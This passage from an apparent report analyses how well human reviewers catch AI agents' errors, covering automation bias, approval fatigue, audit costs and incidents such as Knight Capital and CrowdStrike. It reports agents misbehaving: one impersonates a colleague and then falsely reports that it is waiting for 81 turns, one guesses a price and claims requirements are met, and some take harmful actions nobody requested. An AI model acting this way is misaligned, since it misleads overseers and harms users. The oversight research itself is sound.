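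A reviewer can be right to demand more evidence before refusing a refund. Suppose a reviewer catches 89% of wrong refunds but also refuses 11% of correct ones. Under the standard model of such decisions, demanding more evidence could lower those rates to 70% and 2.4%. At 2,000 requests a day and a 1% error rate, the reviewer would miss about four more wrong refunds a day, costing $233 in total, but would avoid about 160 mistaken refusals. If each mistaken refusal costs $20, the company saves about $3,000 a day. The same shift could be disastrous in cancer screening, where a missed case can be fatal.

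Refund review may not follow the pattern of visual search. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every answer whether they had been right. They also describe experiments in which people classified items one at a time without such feedback. There, people had the opposite reaction when targets were rare and began to count borderline items as targets. A refund reviewer classifies cases and seldom hears how they turned out, so the company would have to measure whether its reviewers become too lenient or too suspicious.

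Reviewers' attention may also drift. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people who searched for targets present in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

### Automation bias

A reviewer can also miss an error because an automated system seems to have dealt with the case already. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated systems. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no warning, as when a reviewer pays a duplicate refund that the agent did not flag. In an error of commission, a person follows the system's wrong advice, as when a reviewer accepts a recommendation to approve a refund even though the purchase date on the screen shows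 the claim is too late.

Kahn and colleagues rely on case studies from cars, aircraft and weapons, which show that the bias can do harm but not how common it is. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite studies in which people took fluent style or the presence of citations as a sign that a language model's answer was correct. They also cite evidence that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own.

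Recent experiments on agents measure how often people accept wrong work. These experiments generally lack a comparison group that looks for the same errors without an agent's assurance, so they can't separate automation bias from the difficulty of the task. Participants' confidence and stated reasons give some indication of which one led them to accept the work.

### Silent defects in an agent's code

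In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it failed the automatic tests and included a comment explaining why. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning it passed the tests but broke one of the written requirements. Participants were told in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions.

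Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%), and the rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Their average confidence was between 3.9 and 4.3 out of 5 whether or not they had fixed the defect, and they rated it 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they failed. A company therefore can't find the weak reviews by asking reviewers how sure they are.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants checked the agent's work beyond running the required tests, but often they only ran the supplied example again or asked the agent to check its own code. They usually lacked a test whose result would differ if the code were wrong. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from a customer's bill. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the defect, because the balance should have been zero, but entering a canceled charge would not have.

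Participants produced evidence that revealed the defect in only 35 cases. In five of these they did not see what the evidence meant, and in four others they recognized the defect but failed to fix it. The other 34 failures happened without such evidence. Skill in the subject helped. Beginners fixed 17% of defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

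A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

### What a better display changed

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a computer-use agent, which operates a web browser for its user. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants ran three tasks at once with the agent. On the hardest task, comparing ticket prices for an aquarium, 10 of 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. Six times the agent guessed a child's price that it could not find,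 and only three participants noticed.

The second study compared three ways to summarize what the agent had done. People identified 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a summary that cited its evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so the ranking is uncertain. However, people who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable, though an agent with a sensible plan can still carry out a step incorrectly. This is fairly direct evidence of automation bias.

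For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new interface around the list of requirements and linked each item to the evidence. Each participant judged four answers with the old interface and four with the new one, and half of the answers were wrong. Accuracy was 73% with the old interface and 77% with the new one, which they do not consider a meaningful improvement. Their reported averages work out to 13 of 24 wrong answers caught (54%) with each interface. The gain came entirely from correct answers, of which participants rejected two with the old interface and none with the new one.

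The new interface saved time. Reviewers who correctly identified a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But when reviewers accepted a wrong answer, their confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7, slightly higher than their confidence in the correct answers they accepted. One likely reason is that the interface relied on the agent's own account to mark requirements as met, so reviewers saw a green check mark even when the agent had wrongly claimed to meet a requirement.

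### What reviewers add

A reviewer who catches only 39% of silent defects still keeps those errors from reaching customers. Reviewers may also notice different problems from those that automatic checks find. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three scientific experiments run by a team of AI agents and a human. In the three experiments, 18%, 8% and 18% of all corrections came from the human catching errors made by others. Agents often found problems in code and logs, while the human noticed results that made no physical sense. The percentages leave out errors that everybody missed, so they don't give the human's catch rate. The human also introduced errors, and once told the team that it had collected no data when the files were already on disk.

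Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite several systems in which a person and an agent together did better than the agent alone. They also cite a review of 106 experiments in which, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Both results can be true if the people would have done even better without the AI. A company that has already decided to use an agent should compare the agent's results with and without a reviewer, counting both the errors the reviewer catches and the correct decisions the reviewer overturns.

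### One session and months of work

The computer-use studies took an hour each and Fleck and Mitroff's search took about 80 minutes, but a refund reviewer might do the same work for years. In the coding and computer-use studies, between a third and two-thirds of the agents' outputs contained hidden errors, far more than the refund agent's 1%. People may also check less carefully when nothing is at stake, and one participant in the coding study gave this as a reason for making less effort.

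Practice could raise or lower the catch rate. In the coding study, participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Dissanayake and colleagues can't tell how much of this increase came from seeing the results, from practice or from differences between tasks. Experienced refund reviewers have an advantage over recruited participants because they know the policy and the usual tricks. But Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who supervise AI for long periods lose the skills they need to do it well. Testing that claim would require following the same reviewers for months. Of these experiments, the mammography study comes closest to routine work, and its 30% miss rate came from specialists who did not know which cases were tests.

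### Ways to raise the catch rate

Many attempts to improve the detection of rare targets have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven experiments in which Wolfe and colleagues tried remedies such as pairing searchers and making them slow down. The only remedy that increased detection was inserting short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, into longer periods of rare targets without feedback. It also increased false alarms. Incentives may help too, since people in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal than when they were equal.

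A company could imitate the bursts by seeding known errors among real refunds. To raise the share of errors from 1% to 10%, it would have to add ten known errors to every 100 real refunds, which would raise the cost per real refund from $1.50 to $1.65. If the catch rate then rose from 70% to 84%, as Wolfe's figures suggest, the break-even error rate would fall from 3.6% to 3.3%.

Extra false alarms could cancel that gain. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* compared seeded targets with double screening, in which two people examine each image. Seeding led to more hits but almost three times as many false alarms, and it did not make people better at telling targets from other items. If refund reviewers refused 3% of correct refunds instead of 1%, and each wrong refusal cost $20, the break-even error rate would rise from 4.0% to 4.4%, despite the higher catch rate.

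Seeding is still the most direct way to measure q. If reviewers catch 70 of 100 seeded errors, the company can be fairly confident that their catch rate for such errors is between 61% and 79%. Evans and colleagues suggest making inserted cases a routine part of quality control in hospitals. A refund company would have to make sure it never pays a seeded refund, and it would learn little about kinds of error it had not thought to seed.

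A second reviewer is expensive for the few extra errors they catch. If two reviewers each catch 70% of errors independently, the second catches 70% of the 30% that the first missed, or 21% of all errors. At $1.50 a check, the second check is worth its cost only when more than 11.9% of $60 refunds are wrong, or for refunds above about $714 when 1% are wrong. If both reviewers have grown used to seeing correct refunds, they will miss more of the same errors, and the second will add even less.

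A majority vote can miss more errors than a single reviewer. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that pooling several people's judgments reduced most kinds of error. It did not reduce misses when 10% of images contained the target, because individuals already missed more than half of the targets. If each of five independent reviewers misses 60% of errors, a majority vote misses 68%. Refusing a refund whenever any of the five objects would reduce the misses to 8%, but it would also block every valid refund that any one of them objected to by mistake.

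Making people work more slowly is not enough by itself. In the coding study, participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognized the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. This difference doesn't show that extra time helps people find defects, because people who recognize a defect then spend time fixing it. Giving reviewers who click quickly a brief chance to withdraw an approval seems more promising, and it would add little delay if payments already wait in a holding period.

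The coding study suggests changing how reviewers spend their time. A refund reviewer could write down the purchase date and count the days before seeing the agent's decision. This would produce evidence of a misread return window, while asking generally whether the refund looks right would not. The reviewer has to fill in this checklist rather than the agent, because the computer-use study shows the risk of checking off items based on the agent's own claims. No experiment described here has tested this checklist on refunds.

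Fewer requests for approval might also help. Mitchell and colleagues describe approval fatigue, in which users who receive many requests stop paying attention to what they approve. They recommend deliberate pauses, staff rotation and training to recognize fatigue. They base this on users' reports and earlier research, and report no experiment that varies the number of requests. Records from products in use give more direct evidence of how people respond to repeated requests.

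### The break-even rule with weaker reviewers

The break-even error rate is k/(q × c), so it rises as the catch rate falls. The last column below gives the refund size above which prior approval is worth $1.50 when 1% of refunds are wrong. The experimental catch rates come from other kinds of work, so they show how much this threshold can change but don't predict how many errors refund reviewers would catch.

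| Catch rate | Example | Break-even error rate for $60 refunds | Refund size worth checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | Easiest silent defect in code | 3.3% | $200 |
| 70% | Refund reviewers, as assumed so far | 3.6% | $214 |
| 54% | Wrong answers from a computer-use agent | 4.6% | $278 |
| 39% | Average silent defect in code | 6.4% | $385 |
| 30% | Weak refund reviewers | 8.3% | $500 |
| 8% | Hardest silent defect in code | 31% | $1,875 |

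If the catch rate falls from 70% to 30%, the company should stop checking refunds between $214 and $500, even though they are as risky as before. A $400 refund with a 1% chance of being wrong has an expected loss of $4 without a check. Including the cost of the check, the expected total falls to $2.70 if the reviewer catches 70% of errors but rises to $4.30 if the reviewer catches 30%. Under the rule, the company correctly skips the weaker check, but it still faces the full $4 expected loss.

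The company can try to improve the check or use alternatives that don't depend on a reviewer's attention. Store credit would reduce the expected loss to $0.80 if, as before, 80% of wrong credits were canceled in time, though some customers would object. A program could compare dates and amounts with the records, as Dubey's fixed checks did, and leave people to judge evidence such as photographs. A hard cap would still limit sudden losses, though not single mistakes.

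Prior approval is also a poor stopgap during a fault if reviewers catch few errors. At an error rate of 5%, a check that catches 30% of errors costs $1.50 and saves $0.90, compared with the $2.10 saved by a check that catches 70%. The company would gain more by withdrawing the bad update faster.

Weaker reviewers justify fewer approvals in advance but larger audits afterward, because an audit can find a fault even if reviewers miss most of its errors. A reviewer who never flags a correct refund needs about 754 checks to reveal the fault if they catch 30% of errors, compared with 321 if they catch 70%. Lowering the catch rate from 70% to 30% raises the best share to audit from 5.3% to 8.1%, and the yearly cost of checks and late detection from about $116,000 to $178,000.

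Audits can take weeks to find some faults, even when the average catch rate suggests a much shorter delay. Suppose half of all faults have a 75% catch rate, like the easiest coding defect, and half have an 8% catch rate, like the hardest. The easy faults take about 299 checks to detect and the hard ones about 2,840, while the average catch rate of about 42% suggests a delay of 544 checks. At 88 checks a day, a hard fault runs for 32 days and costs $155,000 before anyone detects it. By seeding several kinds of known error, the company could learn which ones its reviewers tend to miss and write automatic checks for those first.

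## What is measured in systems already in use

A company that runs an agent can read the agent's volume from the logs. The error rate is harder to measure, because someone has to find out which steps were wrong. The detection delay is harder still, because someone also has to work out when the fault began. Studies of deployed agents have the same problem, and they report much more on volume and approval habits than on errors and delays.

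### How one early error carries forward

In long tasks, one early error can spoil much of the later work. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced the errors in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. At the median, the error that led to the failure came 18% of the way through the run, and the failure became visible after a further 67%. In 72% of the runs, an observation or message contradicted the error before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response removed the error.

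In a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Counting 81 wrong steps would exaggerate how often the agent goes wrong, while counting only the first would understate the damage. For long tasks, it is simpler to treat each task as one step in the exposure formula, so that p is the share of tasks that end badly.

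Early errors can also lengthen the stopping time. Restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 runs, the error was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

The study's runs came from public collections of test runs, not from customers' work, and a language model identified the errors. People had already marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs. In 37 of those, the model placed the origin of the error earlier than they did. The study cannot give an error rate because it included only runs that failed.

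### Why benchmark accuracy is a poor stand-in for p

Once a system is in use, p depends on the model, the software around it, and the company's mix of requests. Wang, Wen and colleagues searched the records of 58 failed runs by one hand-built system. In 26 of them, a content filter had shut down the agent in charge, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written, which a customer would receive like any other answer.

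Many companies don't use benchmarks. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams with agents in production or pilot use for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), and 15 had no set of test tasks with known answers. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and tests comparing versions. Some worked in regulated fields without public data, and others customized the agent so much for each client that no standard test fitted.

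Even an accurate benchmark score doesn't measure how easily a company can pick out the wrong answers. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each agent stated its confidence in each answer, and a clinician would review answers with confidence below a chosen threshold. The researchers set the thresholds on half of the cases and used the other half to test whether agent and clinician together would be right at least 76% of the time.

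Without review, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To reach the 76% target, GPT-5.4 needed review on 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 on 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to which answers were wrong. At those rates, a company with 2,000 requests a day and checks at $1.50 each would spend about $105,000 more a year on review with GPT-5.4 than with Sonnet 5. Across all 16 systems, accuracy was almost unrelated to how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

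No clinician reviewed these cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that 90% of reviewed cases would end up right, which is less demanding than assuming that reviewers catch 90% of errors. For example, if the agent is right on half of the cases it sends for review, a reviewer who catches 70% of the errors and changes no correct answers leaves 85% right. Sonnet 5 would meet the target if 68% of reviewed cases ended up right, but GPT-5.4 would need about 81%.

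Comparing systems by how much review they need at a single target can also be misleading. Two other systems had identical accuracy, but the one with more informative confidence scores needed review on 61.9% of cases, compared with 33.9% for the other. No threshold on its scores came close to the target, so it had to overshoot the target and send more cases to review. A company should compare systems at several targets, using its own cases.

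### What happens to review when volume rises

Programmers usually submit a change to a program as a pull request, which a colleague can review before it takes effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told staff to use AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose to 2.09 times their early-2025 level. Total pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 but the number of reviewers by only 1.5, so the average load per reviewer doubled.

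| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests with no human review grew by more than the percentages show, because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, there were 310 in the later one, and the number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99, a ninefold increase. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. The time available for careful review apparently did not grow with the volume.

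If the refund company's volume and review coverage changed in the same way, while its error rate and its reviewers' 70% catch rate stayed the same, prior approval would stop 48% of wrong refunds instead of 62%. Because there would also be 3.1 times as many requests, 4.3 times as many wrong refunds would get through.

He et al. found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. After an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the code base. The automated reviewers may have caught problems that people no longer looked for. But programmers undo a change only after someone notices a problem, so having fewer people looking could also have kept this share from rising. He et al. acknowledge that the measure misses defects and incidents.

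This evidence comes from one company, with unlimited AI budgets and a public target. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects from 224 organizations. Throughout the period, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no detectable AI use. The rate for those with detectable AI use was typically about eight percentage points lower, but that gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. People reviewed under 30% of pull requests from contributors labeled "fleet operators", but that rate had been only about 50% in early 2024, before the study could detect any AI use.

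He and colleagues likewise found that AI-written changes were no less likely to get human review than other changes by the same person in the same month. The decline in review therefore seems to depend more on how much each person submits than on whether AI wrote it. A rule requiring review of AI-written work would not help if reviewers have no time for it.

Less review per item is sometimes justified. Under the square-root rule for audits, 3.1 times the volume requires only about 1.8 times as many checks. But that rule applies to faults, and defects in code are often unrelated slips, which it doesn't cover.

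### The outages of November 2026

In November 2026, outages across the United States disrupted flights, email and bank transactions. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, reported one explanation in the magazine *Fortune*. AI models had found so many security flaws that technical staff were rushing out patches, some of which broke the systems they were meant to protect. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to work on such flaws alongside 3,000 of its own staff.

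A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, linked badly applied patches to the bank outages and the failure of an internal communications system at the National Security Agency (NSA). The *Washington Sun* reported that bank chiefs and the NSA had told Congress the same. Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, also blamed a flood of patches for some of the outages.

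This is still weak evidence. It consists of a statement from a senator's office, a newspaper's account of what others told Congress, and the opinion of an executive in the security business. Forlini wrote that neither politicians nor companies had clearly explained what happened. Officials had ruled out a coordinated cyberattack, but that does not show that patches were the cause.

If the explanation is right, either the number of patches or the error rate could be responsible. Suppose one patch in 500 causes an outage. A bank that applies 100 patches a month would average one outage every five months. If it applied 1,000 a month, it would average two outages a month, even if its staff were just as careful. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff don't always have time to test every update fully, which would raise the error rate as well. Attackers can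 exploit a known flaw until the bank patches it, so a bank can't stretch out a staged rollout as freely as the refund company can.

### Where companies put the check

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed people who build agents and analyzed 86 systems in production or pilot use. Respondents for 60 of the systems reported how many steps the agent runs before a person intervenes. The limit was at most ten steps in 68% of these systems and fewer than five in 47%. Respondents for 31 systems reported how they judge whether the agent's work is correct. Of these systems, 74% relied on people and 52% used another model, and respondents could choose more than one method.

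The interviewed teams never used a model as the only judge. Some had a model score each output, sent low-scoring outputs to experts and sampled the rest, which combines selective review with an audit. Teams also restricted what agents could do. Some agents could only read data, and others had to pass automatic checks in a test environment before changing anything real.

The 74% figure represents 23 systems. Even with a random sample of that size, the true share could be anywhere from about 55% to 88%, and this sample came largely from the researchers' professional networks and events. The figure also describes the second half of 2025, and agents have become more independent since.

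A ten-step limit gives a person a chance to catch an error before it spreads. In a 33-step run, typical of the longer ones that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied, an error 18% of the way through would come at about step six. A check at step ten could keep it from affecting most of the run, but only if the person noticed an error the agents had missed.

### How often people approve, interrupt or automate approval

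*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published by the AI company Anthropic, reports usage data for Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code. Users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission to act but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many people approve by reflex.

The 97% approval rate could reflect careful review, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands if one in 100 were dangerous. People may also reject plans because they prefer another approach, not because they read plans more carefully. A trial that Anthropic commissioned is better evidence. Paid testers caught only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, and their catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. At a 13.6% catch rate, spending $1.50 on prior approval of each $60 refund would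 be worthwhile only if more than 18% of the refunds were wrong.

Many users have stopped approving each action. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off, and about half of active command-line users have written a rule that lets some commands run without approval. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* cites an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions.

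The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of that study, adds that this share grows with experience. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to move from approving actions beforehand to watching the agent run. The interruption rate doesn't show whether they step in before the damage is done, and it may be higher partly because experienced users set harder tasks.

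In August 2026, Anthropic began to replace most permission requests with a classifier, a program that automatically blocks actions it labels risky. The company compared sessions from May and June that its safety system had flagged. Of the flagged sessions in which people approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those that used the classifier.

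These percentages cover only sessions that the safety system flagged, so they are not error rates for the product. Users also chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic published the figures to justify the change, and a model graded the harm. The company still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### How long errors go unnoticed

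There is much less data on detection delay. He and colleagues measured how long reviews took but not how long defects stayed in the code. Anthropic's post compares how many harmful actions each arrangement let through, not how soon anyone discovered them. Public accounts of failures may give only a total duration. For example, one coding agent took an Amazon cloud service offline for about 13 hours, but that figure doesn't separate D from R.

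Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, sorted AI failures by how they came to light. Some triggered an alert within minutes, and others took hours or days to discover. Bajaj called a failure silent if it emerged only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review, typically weeks or months later. Of 36 incidents documented in public sources such as court papers and companies' own accounts, 53% were silent. (The full set of 50 included invented composites, so the 36 are better evidence.)

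The refund agent's fault would cost $14,400 if someone noticed it after three days, $134,400 after four weeks and $432,000 after 90 days. A category that runs from weeks to months is therefore too broad to use as a value for D.

The 53% is also uncertain. It represents 19 incidents that one independent researcher collected. At least one of Bajaj's six classes of failure is silent by definition, and Bajaj treats the British Post Office's Horizon software as an AI system, although it was a conventional accounting program.

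Bajaj's more useful distinction is between failures that no available measurement could have revealed and those that a known check would have caught if anyone had installed it. Most of the incidents in three of the six classes were of the second kind. A company can detect these failures sooner without new technology. The refund company, for example, could recalculate the days since purchase.

A company that checks its AI system regularly can still miss a problem if it measures the wrong thing. Bajaj cites a study by Pandey in which a system's accuracy stayed between 86% and 88% over five rounds of tests while the variety of its outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. In other cases, the evidence arrives late. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues describe insurance AI agents whose mistakes come to light only through financial losses or delays in approving patients' care.

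### Faults that are in no dataset

An incident enters a public database only after someone has noticed and reported it. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) collected 695 incidents from two such databases. To check for missed incidents, they examined 280 of the 2,775 records their search had left out and found that 23 belonged in the collection. At that rate, the search missed about 230, or a quarter of the relevant incidents in the databases.

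The databases are also incomplete. Wang, Xiao and colleagues compared incidents with "agent" in the title and found 20 in one database and 16 in the other, with only six in both. Ecologists use such overlaps to estimate the size of animal populations. If the two databases collected incidents independently, the six shared incidents out of 20 would suggest that the second database contains 30% of all such incidents. Its 16 incidents would then imply a total of about 53, compared with the 30 that the databases contain together. The true total is probably higher than 53, because both databases rely on media reports and tend to include the same well-known cases. The method also cannot count faults that nobody has noticed.

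Selection can distort the recorded delays in either direction. Public databases may contain too many long delays, because faults that staff fix within an hour rarely make the news. But the databases also miss faults that are still running unnoticed, which have the longest delays.

Even if a company logs every fault it finds, its records can understate the average delay and loss because they leave out faults no one has found yet. Suppose four faults began in the refund agent last year. Audits found three after an average of seven days, and the fourth has now run unnoticed for 180 days. The records show an average delay of seven days and an average loss of $33,600 per fault before detection. Across all four faults, the averages so far are about 50 days and $241,000, and they rise each day the fourth goes unnoticed.

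The company can reduce this bias. When it finds a fault, it can search old refunds for the first one affected, to measure D from the true start. It can plant harmless faults in a test copy of the agent's work and time how long the auditors take to find them. It can also compare the faults that customers report with those that audits find, using the same overlap method. But if the overpaid customers don't report the overpayment and the auditors have misread the return window too, that fault will appear in neither list.

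## Documented cases of one fault repeated many times

Incident databases seldom record when a fault began, when someone learned of it and when it stopped. Official inquiries and companies' own investigations give more of these dates. Most of the best-documented cases involve ordinary software rather than AI, but the losses built up in the same way, with a system repeating one mistake until somebody stopped it.

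### Knight Capital, 2012

On August 1, 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital bought and sold hundreds of millions of shares by mistake in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the incident in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

The fault was in Knight Capital's program for splitting each customer's order into smaller ones and sending them to exchanges. Its servers still held old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That code originally counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest the old code. In late July 2012 a technician installed new code on only seven of the eight servers. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on the old code, so the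 eighth server ran the old code and kept sending smaller orders long after the customers' orders were complete.

The program turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, about 19,000 trades per order and 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold another $3.15 billion short. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, or roughly $10 million a minute.

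Knight's loss is usually given as $440 million, the company's own estimate the day after the trading. The SEC's figure for what Knight ultimately lost, published 14 months later, differs by about 5%, too little to affect any conclusion about the size of the loss. Neither figure includes the $12 million that, according to the SEC (2013), Knight agreed to pay for breaking a market access rule.

Knight had a chance to prevent the whole loss. Starting at 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails with an error message that named the old code. Knight had not designed the e-mails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them, so nobody acted on them and they did not shorten the detection delay, D.

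Senior staff noticed large positions building up as soon as the market opened. The SEC does not say when they realized the trades were errors, but D was probably short and the stopping time, R, probably took up most of the 45 minutes. Knight had no procedure for such an emergency. Its engineers looked for the cause while the program was still trading, and they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Those servers then began running the old code as well.

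If staff had disconnected the program from the market after five minutes, Knight would have lost about $51 million at the average rate. The loss would probably have been smaller, because the attempted repair increased losses in the later minutes. Staff could have disconnected the program without knowing the cause.

Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not connected it to anything that could halt trading. The positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic halt at the limit would have come within the first second or so. Knight relied on people to spot trouble on a monitoring screen that did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

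Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in the live market. Knight fixed the system involved without considering whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. The SEC criticized Knight for responding to each incident so narrowly.

### CrowdStrike, 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside the Windows operating system. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released a faulty update at 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Windows computers that received the update crashed. The update contained patterns for recognizing attacks and was separate from the product's AI models.

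According to TechTarget, Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that 8.5 million machines crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines. On average, about 109,000 machines received the faulty update each minute.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains the crash. The patterns could refer to 21 pieces of information, but the software on the customer's computer supplied only 20. Earlier updates accepted any value for the 21st, so the software never had to look for it. One pattern in the July 19 update required a specific value there, so the software tried to read the missing 21st value and Windows crashed.

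The defect had been on customers' computers for 142 days, since February 28. Shin and Lee would call this period fault latency, the time between the appearance of a defect and its first error. Four updates of the same kind had worked during this period, and CrowdStrike gave them as one reason for trusting the next. Four successes are weak evidence even if the updates are independent, because four updates that each had a 53% chance of failure would all succeed about one time in 20. These four gave no evidence about the defect because none of them used the 21st value.

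The 78 minutes are the sum of D and R. CrowdStrike does not say when its staff first knew about the crashes, so nobody outside the company can separate the two.

Withdrawing the update protected computers that had not yet received it, but technicians had to repair many of the crashed ones by hand. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that many systems were working again within hours. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), the number of its Windows installations online was back to more than 97% of its level the week before the update by July 24, and to about 99% by July 29. Since this number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, recovery was essentially complete after 11 days, 200 times as long as it took to withdraw the update.

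The cost per machine depended on how soon someone could repair it, so withdrawing the update sooner would have helped only by reducing the number of machines that crashed. A staged rollout, which CrowdStrike adopted for updates of this kind after the outage, would have helped in the same way.

Nobody has a reliable figure for the total cost. Parametrix, which models the cost of outages for insurers, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion at the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft. Channel Insider gives the same figure for all affected organizations, but the worldwide loss would have been higher.

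### Michigan's false fraud findings, 2013–15

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a program called MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to look for fraud by people who had claimed benefits. When a claimant's records conflicted with an employer's, the program sent the claimant a questionnaire. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking after their benefits ended. If no answer came within ten days, the program could automatically issue a finding of fraud. The agency then demanded the money back, with interest and a penalty of up to four times the amount.

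The agency later reviewed the fraud findings it had made from October 2013 to August 2015. In 2017 it reported that about 34,000 (85%) of the 40,195 findings made by the program alone were wrong. Staff had taken some part in another 22,589 cases, and 44% of those were wrong.

The error rate was about half as high when humans were involved, but staff may have handled a different mix of cases. Even if the mix was the same, the percentages are a poor measure of how well staff did. Suppose the program proposes 100 fraud findings, of which 85 are wrong, and staff never reject a correct one. If they catch 73 of the 85 wrong findings, 12 wrong and 15 correct ones remain, so 44% of the remainder are wrong. Staff would have caught 86% of the wrong findings, a much higher share than reviewers caught in most of the experiments. When nearly everything a system proposes is wrong, a large share of what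 even good reviewers approve can be wrong.

MiDAS made errors more slowly than Knight's program. Its 34,000 false findings came to about 50 a day, fewer than the refund agent's 80 extra wrong refunds. The total grew so large because the agency let the program decide cases by itself for 22 months, until August 2015.

The agency could have learned of the problem from claimants' protests and appeals. It had formal notice by April 2015, when claimants and the United Auto Workers union sued in federal court. The automatic findings continued for about four more months, which would mean roughly 6,000 more false findings if they were spread evenly over time. D ended no later than the lawsuit, but managers may have known much earlier, in which case D was shorter and R longer.

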